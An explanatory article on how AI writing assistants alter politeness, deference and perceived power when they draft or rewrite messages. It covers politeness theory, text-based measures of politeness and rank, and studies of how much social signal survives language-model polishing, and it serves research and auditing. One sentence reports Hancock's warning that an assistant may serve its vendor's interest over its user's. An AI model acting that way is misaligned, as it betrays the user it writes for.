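# How AI writing assistants shift politeness, deference and perceived power in messages, and how to audit them for it

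## What can a rewritten message change while making the same request?

AI writing assistants suggest replies, complete sentences, and draft or rewrite messages. In *I Can't Reply with That*, Robertson, Olteanu and colleagues (2021) noted that predictive text of this kind was already in products that billions of people use every day. People mostly use these tools to save time or to sound clearer. But an assistant can also make a confident sender seem hesitant, or a friendly one seem cold, without changing any fact or request in the message. A tone shift is a systematic difference of this sort between a sender's own text and the assisted text.

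The wider field is called AI-mediated communication, which Hancock, Naaman and Levy (2020) define, in a paper of the same name, as communication between people in which a computational agent changes, extends or writes messages on someone's behalf to achieve a communicative or interpersonal goal. The ideas that explain why tone matters in such messages are much older than the tools, and a short email is enough to introduce them.

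### One request, four emails

Ana Reyes needs her manager, Joel Okafor, to make a decision about a supplier. The decision was due on Monday, the supplier's quote expires on Friday, and Ana wants an answer by noon on Thursday. She could send any of these messages.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Blunt | The supplier decision was due on Monday. The quote runs out on Friday. Send me your decision by noon on Thursday. |
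| Warm | Hi Joel, hope you're having a good week! Our supplier decision was due on Monday and the quote runs out on Friday. Can you send me your decision by noon on Thursday? Thanks a million! Ana |
| Deferential | Dear Joel, I'm so sorry to bother you with this. The supplier decision was due on Monday, and the quote runs out on Friday. Would you possibly be able to send me your decision by noon on Thursday? I'd be very grateful. Ana |
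| Distant | Dear Mr Okafor, The supplier decision was due on Monday. The quote runs out on Friday. I am writing to request your decision by noon on Thursday. Yours sincerely, Ana Reyes |

All four emails contain the same two facts, the same request and the same deadline. These make up the propositional content, which is what a message states or asks for, apart from how the writer words it. If Joel acted on the content alone, he would do the same thing by the same hour whichever email he received.

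Joel would probably think differently of Ana depending on the version, though. A bare imperative from an employee to a manager is unusual, so the blunt version might lead him to conclude that she sees herself as his equal in this matter or that she is annoyed. Either way, she would seem confident. The warm version would suggest to him that they get on, that rank matters little between them, and that she expects a yes. The deferential version puts him well above her, because she treats something he already owes her as a favour and seems unsure whether she may ask for it. Rank is harder to infer from the distant version, since people write formally to both superiors and strangers, but Joel would notice the missing closeness. If he and Ana normally use first names, he might wonder whether she is starting a paper trail.

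These conclusions are the pragmatic meaning of the emails, which is what a recipient infers from the wording and the situation beyond what the words literally say, including the sender's attitude and standing. *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the linguistic account, in which listeners compare an expression with the alternatives the speaker could have used and ask what knowledge and motives would lead someone to choose it. "Dear Mr Okafor" is cold here only because the sender could have written "Hi Joel".

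### Politeness theory and the inference it allows

*Politeness* (Brown and Levinson, 1987) sets out the standard framework for such choices. It starts from face, the public self-image that people protect for themselves and each other in conversation. Face has a positive side, the wish to be liked and approved of, and a negative side, the wish to be free of impositions. Ana's request threatens Joel's negative face by taking up his time, and his positive face by reminding him that he is late. Brown and Levinson call any move like this a face-threatening act.

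Speakers can soften the threat on either side. Positive politeness is wording that shows liking, interest or common ground, such as "hope you're having a good week" or the "our" in "our supplier decision". Negative politeness is wording that reduces the imposition, such as apologies, indirect requests and hedges (words or phrases like "possibly" that soften a claim or request). Apart from its facts, the deferential email is almost entirely negative politeness. Formality is also negative politeness, because it keeps the writer out of the reader's personal territory, so the distant email belongs on the same side even though it feels very different. Ana's blunt email uses neither kind. She could also have dropped a hint or kept quiet, though the table leaves out those options.

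Using the wrong kind of politeness can do damage. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, contrast two responses to someone's work. One is "I'm somewhat concerned that this approach might not be optimal". The other opens with "I love your creativity here" and then proposes building on it. They argue that where people expect rapport, the hedged version may seem cold or insincere even though its literal content is fine. "More polite" is therefore an incomplete description of a rewrite, because it doesn't specify which kind of politeness changed.

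How much softening does a given act call for? Brown and Levinson's answer is a sum, which *Influence of Social Distance Expressed by Driving Support Agent's Utterance*, a study of software that talks to drivers, sets out in this form:

$$W_x = D(S,H) + P(H,S) + R_x$$

Here *S* is the speaker, *H* the hearer and *x* the act. *D* is the social distance between the two people, *P* is the power the hearer has over the speaker, and *R* is how much of an imposition their culture considers the act. *W* is the total weight of the threat, and a speaker will choose more cautious wording as it increases.

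The theory has no units, but made-up scores from 1 to 5 for each term show how it works. Ana and Joel have worked together for years, so *D* is 1. He is her line manager, so *P* is 3. Asking for a decision that is already late is a small request, so *R* is 1. The total is 5, so an ordinary courteous email is appropriate. If she sent the same request to a chief executive she had never met, *D* might be 4 and *P* 5. The total would double to 10, and a lot of apology would look normal.

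Tone shifts matter because recipients reason in the opposite direction, from the wording back to the relationship. Suppose Joel receives the deferential email and it reads to him like wording for a weight of 9. He knows the request is small, so he subtracts 1 for *R*, which leaves 8 for distance and power together, where he had supposed 4. He infers that Ana finds him more remote or more intimidating than he thought. He can't work out which from the total, because he has one equation and two unknowns, so he looks at the particular words. "So sorry to bother you" suggests power, whereas a surname would have suggested distance. He might also decide that he was wrong about *R*, and that Ana thinks the decision is harder than he does.

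Brown and Levinson remarked that speakers can use politeness as a social accelerator or brake, as Terkourafi (2023) recounts in *Reconfiguring the strategic/non-strategic binary in im/politeness research*. A writer can seek closeness by writing as if the social distance were smaller than it is, or back away by writing as if it were larger. This works only if recipients infer distance and power from the wording. *AI Communication Tone and Consumer Judgment*, which reviews the later literature, likewise reports that power, distance and imposition guide how observers interpret an utterance as well as how speakers choose it.

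*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) gives the most exact account of this backward reasoning. It asks how people infer a relationship from something two people do together, such as biting from the same burrito. In its model, an action involves physical effort and discomfort, which both count against it. The discomfort equals the interpersonal risk of the action multiplied by (1 − *I*)^γ, where *I* is the pair's intimacy and γ sets how quickly intimacy reduces the discomfort. An observer who sees two people share a burrito this way infers that *I* must be high, because a less intimate pair would have cut it in two. Across six preregistered experiments with 1,554 participants, the model captured people's inferences. The experiments tested intimacy, not politeness, so they are evidence that people reason this way in general, but only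 indirect evidence about Joel and his inbox.

In the model, if the food truck is about to close, sharing a burrito may simply be the best way for both people to eat, so the observer should conclude less about how close they are. The same reasoning applies particularly well to AI assistants. Joel will attribute "I'm so sorry to bother you" to Ana unless he knows that software supplied it, in which case the apology is poor evidence of what she thinks of him. Hancock and colleagues left open whether cues of style would lose their value once people understand that AI shapes them, or whether readers would go on holding the sender responsible, as earlier research found they did with spelling mistakes that a spellchecker had missed.

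### Is the theory universal?

Brown and Levinson tried to explain parallels in polite speech across unrelated languages, and their subtitle includes the phrase "some universals". Lim, in *Brown and Levinson's Politeness Framework and Studies on Politeness in the 1990s*, says this claim of universality is the most criticized part of the theory. In *Emic Perspectives on the Positive-Negative Politeness Distinction*, Haugh (2006) compared Chinese, Japanese, and American and Australian English and judged the distinction between positive and negative face to be ethnocentric. He proposed replacing it with a tension between connectedness and separateness.

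The linguist Sachiko Ide raised an objection that bears more directly on the backward inference. She argued in 1989 that much politeness involves no calculation. Speakers of Japanese often pick an honorific from a fixed stock because the setting demands it, which shows that they know their place in that setting. Ide called this discernment and contrasted it with volition, where a speaker works out how best to phrase something. Defenders of Brown and Levinson replied that fixing *P* and *D* at high values for Japanese society gives the same predictions. Terkourafi thinks this reply misses a distinction, and she seems right. Within a given context, some honorifics are expected and others are surprising, and only the surprising ones reveal much about what the speaker intends.

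That point applies well beyond Japanese. If everyone in an office writes "Dear Mr Okafor", he can infer nothing about Ana from the greeting, but he can infer a lot if nobody else there uses it. Recipients interpret a message against both local habits and the sender's own, so the same rewritten sentence may be a large shift for one person and no shift for another.

Tests of the formula's individual terms have also had mixed results. In *An investigation of compliance gaining as politeness*, 155 people imagined themselves in one of eight scenarios that varied distance, power and the size of the request, then rated how likely they were to use 32 polite tactics. Those with power used less politeness, as the theory predicts, but people in close relationships used more than people in distant ones, the reverse of what the *D* term implies. *Politeness in power-asymmetrical e-mail requests of Korean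 and American corporate employees* (2017), in which office workers wrote simulated requests in English, found that power mattered more than familiarity to the Korean employees. A plain sum can't account for this difference because it gives every term equal weight everywhere. The formula is therefore more useful as a list of what recipients look for than as a way to calculate how polite an email should be.

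### When a change of tone changes the content

Sometimes a change in tone also changes the content. Suppose an assistant turns Ana's "The quote runs out on Friday" into "I think the quote runs out on Friday". The added "I think" could be a courtesy that keeps her from sounding bossy, or it could mean that she hasn't checked the date. If Joel reads it the second way, the rewrite has changed what Ana told him.

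Words of likelihood can express either uncertainty or tact. According to *Direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, the theory implies that speakers may alter the probability they state to save someone's face, as a physician might when breaking the news of a possible cancer. Listeners seem to make allowances for this. *Communicating likelihood and managing face* reports that people interpret "possibly" and "probably" differently when the words qualify a criticism or imposition rather than a neutral statement. In a neutral statement, "possibly" best fits a middling probability, but in a face-threatening one it fits increasingly well as the probability approaches certainty, presumably because the listener takes the word for tact.

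This suggests that Joel will read "I think" differently in different parts of Ana's email. In "I think the decision was due on Monday", he will probably hear it as tact, because the sentence reproaches him. He has more reason to hear doubt in "I think the quote runs out on Friday", which reproaches nobody, and he might ring the supplier to check.

However, softening a message does not always change its meaning. In *Politeness and the communication of uncertainty* (2023), people who had to break bad news signalled their reluctance without explicit hedges, and a second group of participants perceived no difference in the meaning of the messages. Perhaps this differs from the earlier result because a phrase such as "I'm afraid" expresses reluctance without changing the claim, whereas "possibly" changes the claim itself. This is a conjecture, but it is useful for checking a rewrite.

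Terkourafi offers a helpful first sort. Some expressions are polite because of their form, others because of what they mean. Swapping a first name for a title and surname changes nothing in the proposition, since both pick out the same person. Changes of that type can pass without further inquiry. For the rest, a working test has three steps:

1. Before seeing the rewrite, the sender writes down each fact in the message, how sure he or she is of it, and what the message asks for, from whom and by when.
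2. Someone who has not read the original answers the same questions from the rewrite alone, and adds whether the date is a deadline or a preference.
3. Anything that has gone missing, appeared from nowhere or changed in strength counts as a change of content, unless it expresses only the sender's attitude to the recipient.

The exception in the last step is necessary because nearly every warm or deferential rewrite would fail without it. Taken literally, "I'm so sorry to bother you" adds the claim that Ana feels regret, which was not in her blunt version.

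All four emails pass. "Would you possibly be able to send me your decision when you have a moment?" fails because it leaves out the Thursday deadline. "It would be lovely to have the supplier sorted by Thursday" also fails, though less obviously. It keeps the date, but a reader could fairly take it for a wish and do nothing. *Asking for help* illustrates this with an example lightly adapted from the philosopher John Searle. "Sam smokes", "Does Sam smoke?" and "Sam, stop smoking!" are all about Sam and smoking, but the first is an assertion, the second a question and the third an order. Similarly, a rewrite that turns a request into an observation changes what the message asks for, even if it keeps every noun.

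Whether adding or deleting "I think" changes the content depends on both what the writer knows and how the reader would respond. Adding it changes the content if Ana is certain of the date and the phrase would make the reader want to check it. Deleting it changes the content if Ana had doubts, which is arguably worse because Joel will now rely on a date she would not have vouched for. Where several readers disagree, the case should be recorded as "unclear". Software that scores politeness by counting hedges can't settle such cases alone because it has no access to what Ana knows. How often assistants' rewrites change meaning in practice is a separate, empirical question.

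### How much of the message is still the sender's?

Hancock and colleagues define AI-mediated communication broadly, but they exclude conversations with assistants such as Siri or Alexa, which don't represent another person, and algorithms that rank news feeds or filter email, which affect communication only indirectly. They include tools for the recipient, such as one that claims to detect emotion or lies in what someone else has written.

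Two dimensions help to sort writing assistants. Magnitude is how much the AI changes, from a corrected spelling to an entire message. Autonomy is how far it can act without the sender's supervision. Robertson and colleagues separate composition suggestions, which appear as the user types, from reply suggestions, which are complete answers to choose from. Tools that draft messages and tools that rewrite them are two more kinds, making four in total.

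| Kind | What the sender supplies | What the assistant supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | The message, as he or she types it | The next few words, to accept or ignore |
| Rewriting | A complete message | New wording for part or all of it |
| Reply suggestions | A choice among the options | A few short, finished replies |
| Drafting | An instruction and perhaps some facts | The whole text, including what to mention and in what order |

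Further down the table, the sender contributes less of the text, but the system's autonomy doesn't increase in the same order. With reply suggestions, the software writes every word, yet Hancock and colleagues say the sender keeps substantial agency because he or she can choose one, edit it or ignore them all. The same holds for a draft that someone reads before sending. Autonomy is high only when the system sends messages unsupervised, as in their examples of automated birthday wishes and meeting scheduling.

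Being able to reject a suggestion helps only if the writer pays attention to it. One of the 15 technology-company employees whom Robertson and colleagues interviewed said that many people go with defaults. Some changes of tone are also easy to miss because they come from leaving something out. Reply suggestions, for example, normally have no greeting. Robertson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which readers found emails from subordinates disrespectful and less appropriate when they lacked a greeting. An employee who taps "Got it!" to answer a manager may not have considered the missing greeting.

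A user can also control a message's wording without controlling the goal the AI optimises for, which Hancock and colleagues treat as a separate dimension. Their examples of goals include seeming attractive, trustworthy or dominant. In Stanford HAI's *When AI Writes Your Email* (2020), Hancock warned that the agent is supposed to work for its user but may serve some other interest if it belongs to Google. Ana might ask a rewriting tool only to make her email clearer and get back a version in which she apologises twice. She can at least compare that version with her original, which she couldn't do if she had asked for a draft from scratch.

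## How are politeness, deference and power measured in text?

To find out whether AI assistants make people sound more deferential, researchers need a way to score deference that doesn't depend on one reader's judgment. Linguists and psychologists have devised several methods, which don't all measure the same thing. Most were developed to study how people write to each other without AI.

Markers, impressions and relationships are easy to confuse. Markers are words and constructions in the text, such as "sorry" or "could you", and software can count them. An impression is what a reader concludes about the writer. The relationship is the actual position of the two people, including who outranks whom and who needs something from whom. Joel is Ana's manager however she writes to him. She might apologise three times in one email because she is afraid of him, or because she apologises to everybody,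 and he might think she is nervous or not notice.

Nearly all the measures start from linguistic markers. Some researchers then checked the markers against readers' impressions, and others checked them against rank. A measure that predicts rank well may therefore not predict well what a reader will think of an email.

### Politeness and respect, as strangers rate them

*A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues, 2013) introduced the Stanford Politeness Corpus, a set of nearly 11,000 requests between users of Wikipedia or of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Each request is two sentences long and ends in a question. Five crowd workers in the United States rated each one on a slider from "very impolite" to "very polite", imagining that a co-worker had emailed it to them. Some people use more of the slider's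 range than others, so the researchers put each rater's scores on a common scale before averaging the five. The averaged scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.7.

The researchers then worked out the average score of the Wikipedia requests that contained each of 20 markers. These are some of them:

| Marker | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | "I really appreciate…" | 0.87 |
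| "Deference" | "Nice work so far…" | 0.78 |
| "Please" inside a sentence | "Could you please…" | 0.49 |
| Counterfactual modal | "Could you…", "Would you…" | 0.47 |
| Apology | "Sorry to bother you" | 0.36 |
| Hedge | "I suggest…" | 0.14 |
| Indicative modal | "Can you…", "Will you…" | 0.09 |
| "Please" at the start | "Please do not…" | −0.30 |
| Claim of fact | "In fact…" | −0.38 |

The software's "deference" marker picks up compliments, which may well come from a superior, and has little to do with placing the recipient above the sender. An auditor who reported that column as "deference" would mislead people. Surprisingly, hedges barely raised the average politeness score, and 28% of requests with a hedge fell in the most polite quarter, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

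The researchers trained a classifier on these markers and the individual words to tell the most polite quarter of requests from the least polite quarter. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On Wikipedia, the classifier was right 84% of the time, compared with 87% for a new set of human raters. When they trained it on Wikipedia and tested it on Stack Exchange, its accuracy fell to 68%, compared with 81% for humans.

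A bigger worry for auditing an assistant is that the classifier never sorted the middle half of the requests. In those two quarters, all five raters agreed on whether a request was polite or impolite only 3% to 8% of the time, compared with 37% to 62% in the top and bottom quarters. An assistant that makes an ordinary office email slightly softer is probably working in that middle range.

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues also used the classifier to study how politeness relates to power. Wikipedia editors elect administrators, who can block other editors and delete articles. Before the election, eventual winners were more polite than eventual losers (0.46 against 0.37, on a scale from 0 to 1). Afterwards, the winners became less polite and the losers became more polite. This fits politeness theory but isn't conclusive, because new administrators also take on new work, and a request to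 stop vandalising a page may be curt whoever makes it.

The differences are also too small to identify anyone's rank from a single request. Among people asking questions on Stack Exchange, those with low reputations averaged 0.68 and those with high reputations 0.64, a gap that is detectable across thousands of requests.

Voigt and colleagues (2017) applied a similar method to speech in *Language from police body camera footage shows racial disparities in officer respect*. People read 414 utterances by police officers during traffic stops in Oakland, California, and rated them for respect, politeness, friendliness, formality and impartiality. The ratings reduced to two dimensions, respect and formality, so an officer could be formal without being respectful. The researchers built a model of each dimension from markers such as apologies, titles and words of reassurance, then ran both models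 on more than 36,000 utterances from 981 stops. Officers spoke less respectfully to Black drivers than to white ones, even after the researchers controlled for the officer's race, the offence, the location and the outcome of the stop.

Their model explained only about a quarter of the variation in the respect ratings, though its errors were no larger than a typical rater's. It is therefore much more reliable for averages over thousands of utterances than for a single sentence. The raters worked from transcripts, so an officer's sneering tone would not have affected the result.

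### Pronouns and "clout"

Kacewicz and colleagues (2014) gave tasks to groups of two to four people and found that leaders used "I", "me" and "my" less than everyone else, and "we", "us" and "our" more. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) describe this finding in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*.

The psychologist James Pennebaker, a co-author of that research, discovered the pattern in his own email. Blattman (2014), in *How your language changes with your power status*, quotes a reply that Pennebaker received from a famous professor, which contains no "I" and one "us". Pennebaker was shocked to find that he followed the pattern too. The anecdote is memorable, but it isn't evidence for the pattern.

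Pennebaker also led the development of Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that reports what percentage of a text's words fall into each of its categories. One of its summary scores, "clout", draws on the pronoun research and is meant to reflect confidence and social authority. LIWC's makers don't publish the formula, so an auditor who found that an assistant had lowered a message's clout score could not trace the drop to particular words.

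A more basic problem is that clout and pronoun counts may be poor measures of power. In two studies reported in *The language of power* (Körner, Overbeck and colleagues, 2024), 400 people wrote descriptions of themselves, averaging about 50 words, and rated their own sense of power, meaning how far they felt able to influence others. Five strangers read each description and guessed the writer's ratings. In the first study, clout had a correlation of only 0.14 with the power that readers perceived and 0.04 with the power that writers felt. Körner and colleagues also found no link between felt power and pronouns. They suggest this may be because they used self-descriptions, whereas earlier research used emails, letters and chats. That is plausible, since it is hard to describe yourself without saying "I", but it also means that the meaning of a pronoun count depends on the kind of text.

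### Do readers perceive the power that a writer tries to project?

Jennifer Overbeck, the management professor on that team, told INTHEBLACK, an Australian accounting magazine, that they wanted to know whether others pick up on the power that people try to convey. But according to Melbourne Business School's *The way you write reveals how powerful you think you are*, participants wrote their descriptions before the researchers introduced the idea of power, so that they would be unlikely to pose. The results therefore concern the power that writers felt and don't show whether people can convey more power than they feel.

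Readers guessed writers' felt power fairly well. The average of five strangers' ratings correlated at 0.50 with the writers' own when people described themselves in general, and at 0.37 when they described themselves at work. For single readers, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.24. Readers were accurate partly because people who described themselves positively felt more powerful, and readers also rated them as more powerful. When Körner and colleagues held positivity constant, the correlations for five readers fell to 0.37 and 0.26.

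In both studies, writers who used more tentative words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", felt less powerful and also seemed less powerful to readers. Hedging is therefore one of the better markers for an audit of perceived power, even though it made little difference to politeness in the Stanford corpus.

Other cues affected readers' impressions without reflecting how writers saw themselves. Readers saw writers as more dominant when they used "I" less (correlations of −0.19 and −0.14), but use of "I" had almost no relation to how dominant the writers considered themselves (0.04 and −0.08). The data therefore support a link between "I" and impressions of dominance, although Overbeck told the business school that dominant people themselves avoided the word. Length had a correlation of 0.17 with the prestige that readers perceived, but this came from descriptions of people's jobs that averaged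 52 words, not from emails, as INTHEBLACK's report suggests.

Overbeck thought it reasonable to assume that people could change their wording to look more powerful, but said, "We didn't test it". Experiments that vary the wording are better evidence. In *Using abstract language signals power*, participants in seven experiments saw people as more powerful when they used abstract rather than concrete language. This suggests that wording can create an impression of power, whatever the writer feels. Politeness scores and pronoun counts don't measure abstractness. If an assistant changed "the van came at four" to "deliveries have been unreliable", the writer might seem more powerful without any change in either measure.

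### Echoing the other person

Another approach looks at how closely people copy each other. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Echoes of Power*, studied language coordination, the tendency to match a partner's use of small grammatical words without noticing. They counted eight classes of these words, including articles, prepositions and quantifiers. For a class *m*, the coordination of person *b* towards person *a* is:

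$$C^m(b,a) = P(\text{reply has } m \mid \text{message has } m) - P(\text{reply has } m)$$

Suppose Joel sends Ana 20 emails, and ten of them contain a quantifier such as "many". Ana uses a quantifier in eight of her ten replies to those, and in four of her other ten. Her overall rate is 12 in 20, or 0.6, and her rate after a quantifier from Joel is 0.8. Her coordination towards him is the difference, 0.2. Subtracting her overall rate means that a general habit of using quantifiers isn't counted as imitation.

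The researchers applied this to about 240,000 exchanges between Wikipedia editors and 50,000 between lawyers and justices at the US Supreme Court. Lawyers echoed justices more than justices echoed lawyers. They also echoed the justices who later voted against them more than those who voted for them, presumably because those justices needed more persuading. On Wikipedia, people echoed administrators more than they echoed ordinary editors.

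Editors echoed less after they were promoted to administrator, as the theory predicts. Administrators nevertheless echoed more than other editors did, because the kind of person who wins election already echoes a lot. The researchers needed the election dates to separate this personality trait from the effect of rank.

Still, coordination is a weak clue to who has power. A classifier that used it to pick the higher-status person in a pair was right 58% of the time on Wikipedia and 70% in court. When trained in one setting and tested in the other, it did slightly better than chance. A classifier that used all the words was 99.5% accurate in court, because lawyers say things like "Your honor", but it did worse than chance when tested on Wikipedia.

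Xu, Cole and Reitter (2018), in *Not that much power*, doubt that power causes the echoing at all. They reanalysed the same two collections and first found signs of the original effect, but when they controlled for the length of the message being answered, the effect vanished on Wikipedia and reversed in the Supreme Court. They conjecture that the earlier finding came from a link between power and length, though that link was very weak in both collections, so the explanation is incomplete. Experiments can assign power instead of observing it, and in some that used instant messaging, people given a low-power role accommodated their partner's style more. A reasonable reading is that power can affect echoing, but that coordination scores from ordinary correspondence don't reliably reveal it.

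Pronoun use and coordination can also give conflicting results for the same model. Vijjini and colleagues had language models play pairs such as a principal and a teacher. GPT-4.1's low-status characters used "I" words more than its high-status ones (2.3% of words against 1.7%), as Kacewicz and colleagues would expect. Yet the two groups' scores differed by only 0.1 on a modified measure of coordination that runs from 0 to 8, which would be odd if pronoun use and coordination were both good measures of power.

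### Predicting rank from the Enron emails

After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, investigators published a huge collection of its employees' emails. Researchers could match these with job titles, which gave them a rare record of real office correspondence between people whose ranks they knew.

Prabhakaran, Rambow and Diab (2012), in *Predicting Overt Display of Power in Written Dialogs*, had people label sentences that restrict the recipient's choices more than the request itself requires. For example, "I need the figures by five, no excuses" would count. Their software found these sentences with an F-score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, of 65.8 out of 100 when it had human labels for each sentence's purpose, such as requesting or informing. The score fell to 55.6 without those labels.

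These labels describe how a sentence comes across. Prabhakaran and Rambow (2014) studied actual hierarchy in *Predicting Power Relations between Participants in Written Dialog from a Single Thread*, where they tried to predict which of two people was the other's superior. Their predictions improved when they added features of the conversation, such as who started it and whose requests went unanswered. An assistant that rewrites one message doesn't change these features, so Ana's standing could be obvious from the thread even if the assistant makes her writing sound grander.

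Models of this type also learn wording specific to one company. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues point out that earlier work on Enron had picked up cues such as the word "termination", which are unlikely to work elsewhere. Rank is also only one kind of power. Joel outranks Ana, but if only she understands the supplier's contract, he may need her more than she needs him this week.

### The formality score

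Heylighen and Dewaele (1999) proposed a measure of formality that needs no list of polite words. It uses parts of speech, each as a percentage of all the words in the text:

$$F = \frac{(\text{nouns} + \text{adjectives} + \text{prepositions} + \text{articles}) - (\text{pronouns} + \text{verbs} + \text{adverbs} + \text{interjections}) + 100}{2}$$

The formula measures formality as how little a text relies on its context. "He did it there yesterday" scores low because it is meaningless unless you know who, what, where and when. A sentence that names all of these needs more nouns and prepositions, so it scores higher. A test of the formula on different types of language ranked them sensibly. In English, phone conversations scored in the mid-30s and informational writing around 60.

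This is good evidence that the score separates chat from reports, but much weaker evidence that it measures social distance, which is what most people mean when they call an email formal. Changing "Hi Joel" to "Dear Mr Okafor" has little effect on the score because it mostly replaces one name with another. A technical note between two close friends could easily score higher than a stiff letter of apology.

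One style score can change when others don't. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) had language models write emails, job applications and resignation letters from pairs of prompts that made the same request in different styles. Of the three measures they used (formality, clout and the density of politeness markers), only formality differed consistently, so an audit that relied on clout alone would have missed the change in style.

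### One request, scored by hand

Suppose Ana writes a short request to Joel, and an assistant rewrites it.

- **Original:** I need your decision on the supplier by noon on Thursday. Can you do that?
- **Rewrite:** Sorry to bother you about our supplier. Could you please send your decision by noon on Thursday?

A simple way to measure politeness is to find the Stanford markers in each version and average their published scores. The original has an "I" at the start (0.12), a "you" or "your" later in a sentence (0.05) and "can you" (0.09), for an average of 0.09. The rewrite has an apology (0.36), "could you" (0.47), "please" inside a sentence (0.49), "our" (0.08) and "you" (0.05), for an average of 0.29. This method leaves out the corpus's two long lists of positive and negative words and is cruder than the real classifier, which weighs all the features together.

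Pronouns are easy to count. The original has 15 words, with one "I" and no "we" words. The rewrite has 17 words, with no "I" and one "we" word ("our").

For formality, the original has eight words that raise the score (four nouns, three prepositions and an article) and seven that lower it (four pronouns, including "your", and three verbs). The difference is 1 word in 15, or 6.7%, so the score is 53.3. The rewrite has eight words that raise the score (four nouns, three prepositions and an adjective) and eight that lower it (four pronouns, three verbs and "please", counted as an adverb), so it scores 50.

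| Measure | Original | Rewrite | What the change suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average politeness of markers | 0.09 | 0.29 | More polite |
| "I" words / "we" words | 6.7% / 0% | 0% / 5.9% | A more powerful writer |
| Formality score | 53.3 | 50.0 | Slightly less formal |

The politeness and pronoun results contradict each other if an auditor treats both as signs of power. Politeness theory predicts that the writer of the more polite version has less power, but the pronouns in that version are typical of a leader. Most readers would surely agree with the politeness score and find the rewrite more deferential, because Ana now apologises for asking Joel to do his job.

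The pronoun count goes wrong because "Sorry to bother you" leaves out the "I'm" in "I'm sorry to bother you". No reader would care whether the assistant wrote the full phrase, but with it, each version would have had one "I" and most of the contrast would have disappeared. The formality result is just as fragile. Some software treats "your" and "our" as determiners instead of pronouns, which changes the scores to 56.7 and 55.9, nearly a tie.

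A single word can reverse the result for a short message, so averages of these measures mean little without many messages. Even then, an auditor should report each measure under its own name rather than combine them into a general "deference" score.

### Sincerity, sarcasm and routine

Suppose Ana writes to Joel, "Thank you so much for getting back to me so quickly." She is grateful if he replied within ten minutes and furious if he took three weeks, but any score that depends only on her words will be the same in both cases. Her sentence contains the marker with the highest politeness score in the Stanford corpus. A better word list wouldn't help, because the two cases differ in the date of Joel's email.

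The Stanford raters could also have taken a sarcastic compliment at face value, because they saw only two sentences and knew nothing about what had happened before. A classifier trained on their ratings would learn the same mistake. People or software with access to the whole thread would have a better chance of recognizing the sarcasm.

Habitual phrases cause a less obvious error. "Sorry to bother you" counts as an apology every time, even if Ana writes it to everyone, including the intern. Comparing the message with others she has sent, to Joel and to other people, can show that an apology is unusual for her, but not that she means it.

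### Languages with grammatical honorifics

English speakers can leave politeness markers out. This is much harder in Japanese and Korean, where writers have to choose between verb forms that depend on the relationship between the people involved. In Japanese, Ana could ask for her decision with *okutte* ("send it", to a friend), *okutte kudasai* ("please send it") or *okutte itadakemasen ka*, which uses a humble verb for receiving a favour and means roughly "could I not receive the favour of your sending it?" The three requests differ mostly in their verbs, and none contains a pronoun.

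A translated list of English markers would therefore miss many of the relevant signals. Adding honorific forms to the list isn't enough, because the setting often dictates them, as Ide argued. An auditor would have to know which form people expect between these two colleagues and score any departure from it. Even then, a drop to a plainer form could be a serious insult or a sign of friendship.

The pronoun measure also transfers badly to Japanese and Korean, because writers usually omit "I" and "you" when the meaning is clear and often address a superior by title instead of using any word for "you". A low rate of "I" is normal grammar in these languages. The formality formula works poorly too, because it counts articles like "the", which neither language has. Even in French, which is closer to English, a count of second-person pronouns would combine *tu* and *vous*, though switching between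 them can change a relationship more than adding hedges does.

Translating the messages into English before scoring them would make the measurement worse, because "Could you send it?" can translate several Japanese forms that a manager would take quite differently. Each language needs its own markers and raters, and the raters should know the workplace conventions as well as the grammar.

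## What do assistants do to tone when they rewrite?

Researchers can score the same message before and after an assistant rewrites it. The most detailed tests of this kind are MEZZO, which Chen and Chen built to measure how much a reader can still tell about a sender after a language model polishes the message (*LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, 2026).

### Polishing as a channel

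Chen and Chen treat the assistant as a channel, like a phone line, with the sender's state (such as how polite, hostile or distressed they are) at one end and a reader's guess about it at the other. Because the sender's state can't be observed directly, Chen and Chen use people's ratings of the original message as a stand-in. For politeness, those ratings come from the Stanford corpus.

They first trained a language model to predict the ratings from unpolished messages. This model acts as the reader. They then gave a fresh set of messages to four small open models with the instruction "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning", and had the reader score each message before and after. Their main measure, retention, is the share of the reader's accuracy that survives:

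$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{corr}(\text{score of polished message},\ s)}{\text{corr}(\text{score of original message},\ s)}$$

The reader's politeness scores for the original requests had a correlation of 0.575 with human ratings of those requests. After Llama-3.1-8B polished the requests, the correlation between the reader's scores and the same human ratings fell to 0.387, so retention was 67% (0.387 / 0.575).

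A model trained on the original messages might make mistakes on any reworded version. To control for this, Chen and Chen used software to translate every message into German and back, which changes the words without trying to improve them. The table includes this control with some of the other results. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and toxicity is how hostile people found a comment.

| Rewriter and request | Tokens changed | Politeness retained | Toxicity retained |
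|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, "polish" | 10% | 97% | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B, "polish" | 13% | 95% | 90% |
| Translation into German and back | 21% | 89% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, "polish" | 25% | 90% | 76% |
| Qwen3-14B, "more professional" | 29% | 81% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, "polish" | 36% | 67% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, "more professional" | 63% | 42% | 28% |

Across all 14 combinations of rewriter and request, each ten percent of tokens changed lowered politeness retention by 7.8 points and toxicity retention by 9.7 points. It lowered retention of irony, empathy, sentiment and topic by less than one point each.

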